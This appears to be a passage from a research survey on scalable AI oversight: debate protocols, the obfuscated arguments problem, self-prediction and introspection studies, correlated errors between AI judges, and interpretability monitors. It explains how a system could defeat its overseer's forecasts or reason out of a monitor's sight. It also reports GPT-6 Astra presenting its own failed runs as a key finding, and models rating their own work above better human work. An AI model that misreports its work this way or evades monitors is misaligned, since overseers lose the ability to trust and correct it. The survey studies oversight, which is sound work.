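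| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot's second test has to use stronger axioms than its first. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof of cooperation. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself.

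None of the three cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided its own axioms are sound. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so no opponent of FairBot can get more than 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this reasoning to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

These programs search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. FairBot defects against itself if k is too small and cooperates if k is above some threshold. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot would do against itself, and every one either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

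The bounded theorem extends to pairs of different programs. The programs must cooperate when they find a proof, and the length of proof they consider must grow faster than the length of the opponent's code. The theorem also requires a proof system that can express large numbers compactly and verify its own proofs efficiently.

Searching for a proof takes the most computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, so trying every possible proof is impractical even for short proofs. A program that is good at finding proofs could do much better, but the theorem guarantees cooperation only if the search finds the proof.

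### Debate before a weaker judge

Most long computations don't produce answers as easy to check as a pair of factors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second AI system of equal ability to find the first system's errors. The two systems debate, and a weaker judge, such as a person, decides which one wins.

Suppose one debater claims that a computation of 1,048,576 steps ends in "yes". The debater then states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and the opponent chooses a half to dispute. They divide that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check. The judge never runs the whole computation, but the opponent has to know enough about it to choose a half that contains an error each time.

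Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a polynomial-time judge can use debate to decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Some of these problems may take exponentially many steps to solve, so the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases, and argues that the theory should concentrate on what systems can learn.

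The judge's share of the work can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits of a suitable debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for debaters with unlimited computing time. Their theorem covers a computation that takes T steps, uses S units of memory and may use human judgements. The honest debater needs about T × log T steps, even if its opponent has unlimited time. The judge needs about S × log T steps and a fixed number of human judgements. Ignoring constants, for a million-step computation with 1,000 units of memory, the honest debater needs about 20 million steps and the judge about 20,000.

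In the simplest version, human judgements are always consistent and the debaters follow explicit instructions. Further theorems cover cases where judgements vary at random, and cases where the debaters propose a solution to a problem and argue for it. The debaters must always be able to predict how a person would answer, since only the judge consults real people. They must also write out the whole argument in enough detail that people could in principle check all of it.

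### When nobody can find the error

When debaters don't write out the whole argument, it can contain an error that neither of them can find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of the number. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But to identify a false claim, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no known method does this in a reasonable time. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments.

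In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and no longer has to find the error. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains if the next round supports this and loses otherwise. The last round uses human judgement.

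Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater has any idea which. The estimator gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true. Any claim the prover picks will be true nine times out of ten, so on average the prover can't gain by saying the estimate is too high or too low.

The theorem for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim that may come up and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ, for some fixed ρ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all of ten claims to be true has ρ = 10. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability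 incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

If these assumptions hold for nearly all questions, then in any equilibrium where the prover commits to its strategy first, it answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. Here ε is a small number chosen in advance, and its size affects the cost. The estimator needs a circuit whose size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

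where q is the number of smaller claims per round, n the length of the question and d the number of rounds. Each gate may consult the prover's strategy. Going from two claims per round to ten multiplies q × 2^(3q) from 128 to about 11 billion, so q has to stay small. The permitted error η is ε/ρ^(d+1), which shrinks quickly as the debate gets longer.

The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only when the argument is very stable. If each claim in the million-step computation is divided into two halves that must both be right, then ρ is 2 and d is 20, so 1/η² alone exceeds four trillion, and writing out all million steps would take much less work. The protocol saves work when many pieces of evidence support each conclusion and no single piece is essential. In both cases, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover it checks.

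### Checking a single system

Debate assumes that the two systems are about equally able and that one of them has a reason to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines what a judge can verify with only one system. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that, for fully specified mathematical computations, a polynomial-time judge can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover. The method fails when the computation depends on human judgement or another source whose workings nobody can write down.

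No method can work for all such computations. Suppose the question is whether a lawyer would accept an odd number of 1,000 contract clauses. Changing any one judgement changes the answer, so the judge would have to check all 1,000. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the answer stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. The judge can then check a sample. If the answer stays the same when 1% of the judgements change, the number the judge must check is some constant times 100, however long the computation. The most efficient version protects only against provers limited to polynomial time.

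All these methods also need a judge whose judgements are right. Nayebi (2026) makes this point about debate in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. He also proved that getting N agents to agree on M objectives to within ε can require them to exchange a number of bits proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε), even if they have unlimited computing power. This bound is small for one overseer, one system and one objective, so communication is a serious obstacle mainly when there are many agents or objectives.

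### Knowing what the other system knows

An overseer can check every claim a system makes and still miss information the system has. Suppose a purchasing program recommends a supplier with a fair price and good references. The program has found signs in the records that the supplier is about to go bankrupt, but its recommendation leaves them out and contains only true statements.

In 2019 Christiano proposed a condition that would exclude such cases, called ascription universality. Roughly, the overseer must know everything that the computation it oversees knows, for any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. Under this condition, someone who saw both the overseer's answer to a question and the belief ascribed to the computation should have no reason to depart from the overseer's answer. The overseer doesn't have to reproduce the computation's steps, and it may use the computation's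 code and internal state.

One objection is that the condition depends on what counts as a reasonable ascription of belief. A program may act on a regularity in its data without storing it as anything like a statement. Under a strict rule for ascribing beliefs, the program counts as knowing very little and the condition is easy to meet, but under a generous rule the overseer may have to recover every regularity that affects the program's behaviour.

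Recovering them may also take more computation than using them. A program can apply a scrambled table of numbers instantly, but working out what the table represents might take far longer than running the program. The condition would then fail even though the overseer could see every number.

Checking an equally capable system has a further difficulty. A program with slightly more time than the overseer can run the overseer, get its forecast of the program's next output, and output something else. The program can therefore compute its own next output, but the overseer's forecast is wrong.

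## How well AI models predict and judge themselves and their peers

Impossibility proofs concern the hardest member of a class to predict, such as a program written to do the opposite of what its overseer predicts. Experiments with language models are a less demanding test, since they measure how often a model is right about itself or another model on tasks researchers chose.

### Training a model to predict itself

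Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked language models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked whether a model would continue the series 1, 4, 6 with an even or odd number, what the second character of its answer would be, or whether it would pick the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the actual task in a separate conversation and compared its response with its prediction.

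Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them, training them further on a narrow set of examples. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets left out of the training.

Training a model to predict itself might only teach it facts about its behaviour that any other model could also learn. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B, using as many examples as Llama had received about itself. Llama still predicted itself better, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match, without further training in self-prediction.

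Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out what it would answer and then identifying the property it was asked about. Without written reasoning, it has to do this in a single pass through its layers. A 500-token story takes 500 passes to write, so to predict the story this way, the model would have to do the work of all 500 in one. That may be why the models failed on long outputs such as stories. Even when predicting only the third word of its own answer, GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

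In this design, the target is never given the forecast, so it can't do the opposite of what was predicted, as the programs in the diagonal argument do. A high average score in these tests therefore does not count against that argument. The tests can show how much a model can predict about a target that does not react to its forecasts.

### Whether a peer could do as well

Later studies differ on whether a model has any information about itself that a well-informed peer could not obtain. Song and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

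Song and colleagues also examined sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model can identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, but this doesn't require self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a different model that reads the same prompt and sentence can also infer the temperature from the style of the text.

Another, simpler explanation for Llama's 17 points is that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. If that fully explains the result, a model nearly identical to Llama would have done almost as well as Llama at predicting Llama. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, discusses this objection and partly concedes it. The paper attributes a model's advantage to its access to its own learned abstractions,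 and accepts that the results don't demonstrate that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

A newer paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about how their own behaviour would change if the prompt were different, and on the same kind of claims about each other. Training substantially improved their accuracy, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

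*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helped in predicting the model's other answers, then replaced that explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the outside model was stronger. For most of the models, this could be because they had access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also showed the effect. Because the replacements always came from other families, the experiment can't distinguish self-knowledge from mere similarity between the explaining model and the one being predicted.

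A model can describe itself fairly accurately without knowing anything particular about itself. If most models refuse a certain kind of request about 30% of the time, a model that gives 30% as its own rate will be nearly right. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore compared models' self-descriptions with an outside view based on how other models behave, using nine benchmarks and twelve models from six labs. It concluded that the self-descriptions are generic, and it found no sign that more capable models do better.

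*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which models seemed to report on their internal states. In one, the prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. Researchers measured how strongly the model represented each answer internally, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, giving it only the embeddings of the two names, "France" and "Rome", and no information about what happened inside the model. It was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

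They also tested whether models can detect tampering. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey had added the vector for some concept to the activations of Claude models, which are the vectors that a model computes in its layers, and found that the models sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open-weight models frequently reported this as tampering too, even after an explanation of the difference. They seem to notice that something is odd, without being able to tell where it came from. (Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic.)

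On this evidence, a current model has at most a small advantage over a good outside observer, which is fairly encouraging for oversight between equals. But in the fine-tuning experiments, the peer model learned from thousands of labelled examples of the target's behaviour, and an overseer that meets a new system would have none.

### Why similar models are poor checks on each other

A similar model is a bad choice for catching a system's mistakes, even though it would seem the obvious overseer if models best predict those that resemble them.

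Suppose a worker and a checker each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is right on 900 of them. The checker approves the worker's answer when it matches its own. How well this works depends on whether they go wrong on the same questions:

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Overlapping mistakes | 860 | 80 | 60 |
| Identical models | 900 | 0 | 100 |

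If the checker's mistakes are independent of the worker's, it approves 820 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If their mistakes overlap, it approves 920, of which 60 are wrong. The checker is equally accurate in both cases, and it predicts the worker better in the second because they agree more often. A checker identical to the worker predicts every answer and catches no mistakes. Predicting that the worker will wrongly answer "yes" doesn't help a checker catch the mistake if it would also answer "yes". The problem is smaller when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with the factors of a number, because the checker doesn't have to rely on its own attempt.

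*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of this overlap called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It adjusts for chance because two accurate models agree on most questions just by both being right. In the example, independent models would agree 82% of the time, and the overlapping ones agree 92% of the time. That is 10 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, or about 0.56 on a scale where independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models give to the answers they don't choose.

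Using this measure, the paper found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. This combination is unfortunate because people are likely to rely on AI judges most for work that is too hard for people to check themselves.

Toloka has published more recent evidence of the same kind, though it also has services to sell. Its *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* tested AI agents on tasks that involve applying a business's policies. When two models from different labs both failed a task, they made at least one identical error in 71% of cases, against a baseline of 30%. A checker from another lab may therefore be less independent than one would hope.

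A model's own output is the extreme case of output from a similar model. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the best models met 65% of the standards for a human employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

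In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. People had graded the work by hand, which showed that the models had misjudged it.

A gap in judgement is enough to make a model overrate its own work, even without vanity or the ability to recognize its own writing. In the October tests, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still drew a chart crammed with too much information. A model that can't tell why a simpler chart is better will probably draw a cluttered one and then miss the problem when judging it. Researchers disagree about whether models can recognize their own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* cites two studies that found above-chance recognition and another, of ten models,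 that found it rarely rose above chance.

### When the overseer and the system have equal ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a guard and the system it oversees, which they call Houdini. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, for each of the two roles. If the guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the probability that the guard wins is

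1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it about 91%. But the 50% is true by definition, because the ratings are fitted to the results of the games. Comparing the two at equal *general* ability is more informative. Engels and colleagues take general ability from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. They assume that a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model can't play any better.

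Equally able players can have unequal chances of winning. In one counting game, two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can guarantee a win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play this game. Among the most capable models, the first player could always win, even against an equally able opponent.

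In the debate game, two models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge then chose which side was correct. The judge couldn't see the article the question was based on. A judge whose rating equals the debaters' is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin between the two sides.

However, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges improved with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant. Two other question sets showed a similar pattern, though the results on one were rather noisy, and on a fourth neither side's rating changed much. If the trend holds, a judge no more capable than the debaters will do better as all three improve together.

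This result is tentative because each dataset supplied only 20 questions and the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind current ones. The game also doesn't test the theorems about debate, which assume that an honest debater follows a particular protocol. Other games gave different results. In one, the guard had to find faults planted in a piece of code. Guards began with an advantage, but greater ability barely helped them, while it helped the other side a lot.

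How guards fare against Houdinis of equal ability also determines whether a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, can oversee a much stronger system. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched. A guard then beats a system 400 points above it 9% of the time. With an intermediate overseer halfway between them, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, so the chance falls to 6%. If guards instead have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain succeeds 58% of the time.

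In their numerical examples, Engels and colleagues calculated that the chance of success was below 52% for systems 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and lower for larger gaps.

### Reading a peer's internal state

All these overseers see only what the other system writes. An AI company can also record a model's activations, which give an overseer information beyond the model's behaviour if anyone can interpret them.

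In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model to translate its activations into words and back. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it. Another, cut down to the model's earlier layers, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. After preliminary training on summaries of text, the pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Training with the reward raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

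The descriptions can reveal what a model is about to do. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the second line ended in "rabbit". To test whether this plan had any effect, the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

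In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began writing in it. They also suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

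The translations also contain made-up details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the translation may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations for neighbouring tokens. Despite these errors, AI agents auditing a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave were better at finding out what was wrong with it when they had the translations.

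*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes another technique, which identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. Some of these concepts never appear in the model's output.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic now gives such methods priority. Overseers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but his team does not yet consider these tools reliable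 enough to be a primary line of defence.

Access to a system's internals would help an equally capable overseer most in catching omissions, such as when a purchasing program has evidence that a supplier is failing but leaves it out of its report. The overseer's forecasts could still fail if the system received them before acting. For example, a model that planned to rhyme with "rabbit" could choose another word if it received the translation of that plan in time.

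Reading everything would also take far more computation than the system itself uses. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes, and it writes a separate description for every activation. If each description is 150 tokens long, describing one activation for each token of a 1,000-token answer takes 150,000 tokens. An overseer using the same amount of computation as the system could read an activation for only about one token in 150, and would have to choose which tokens.
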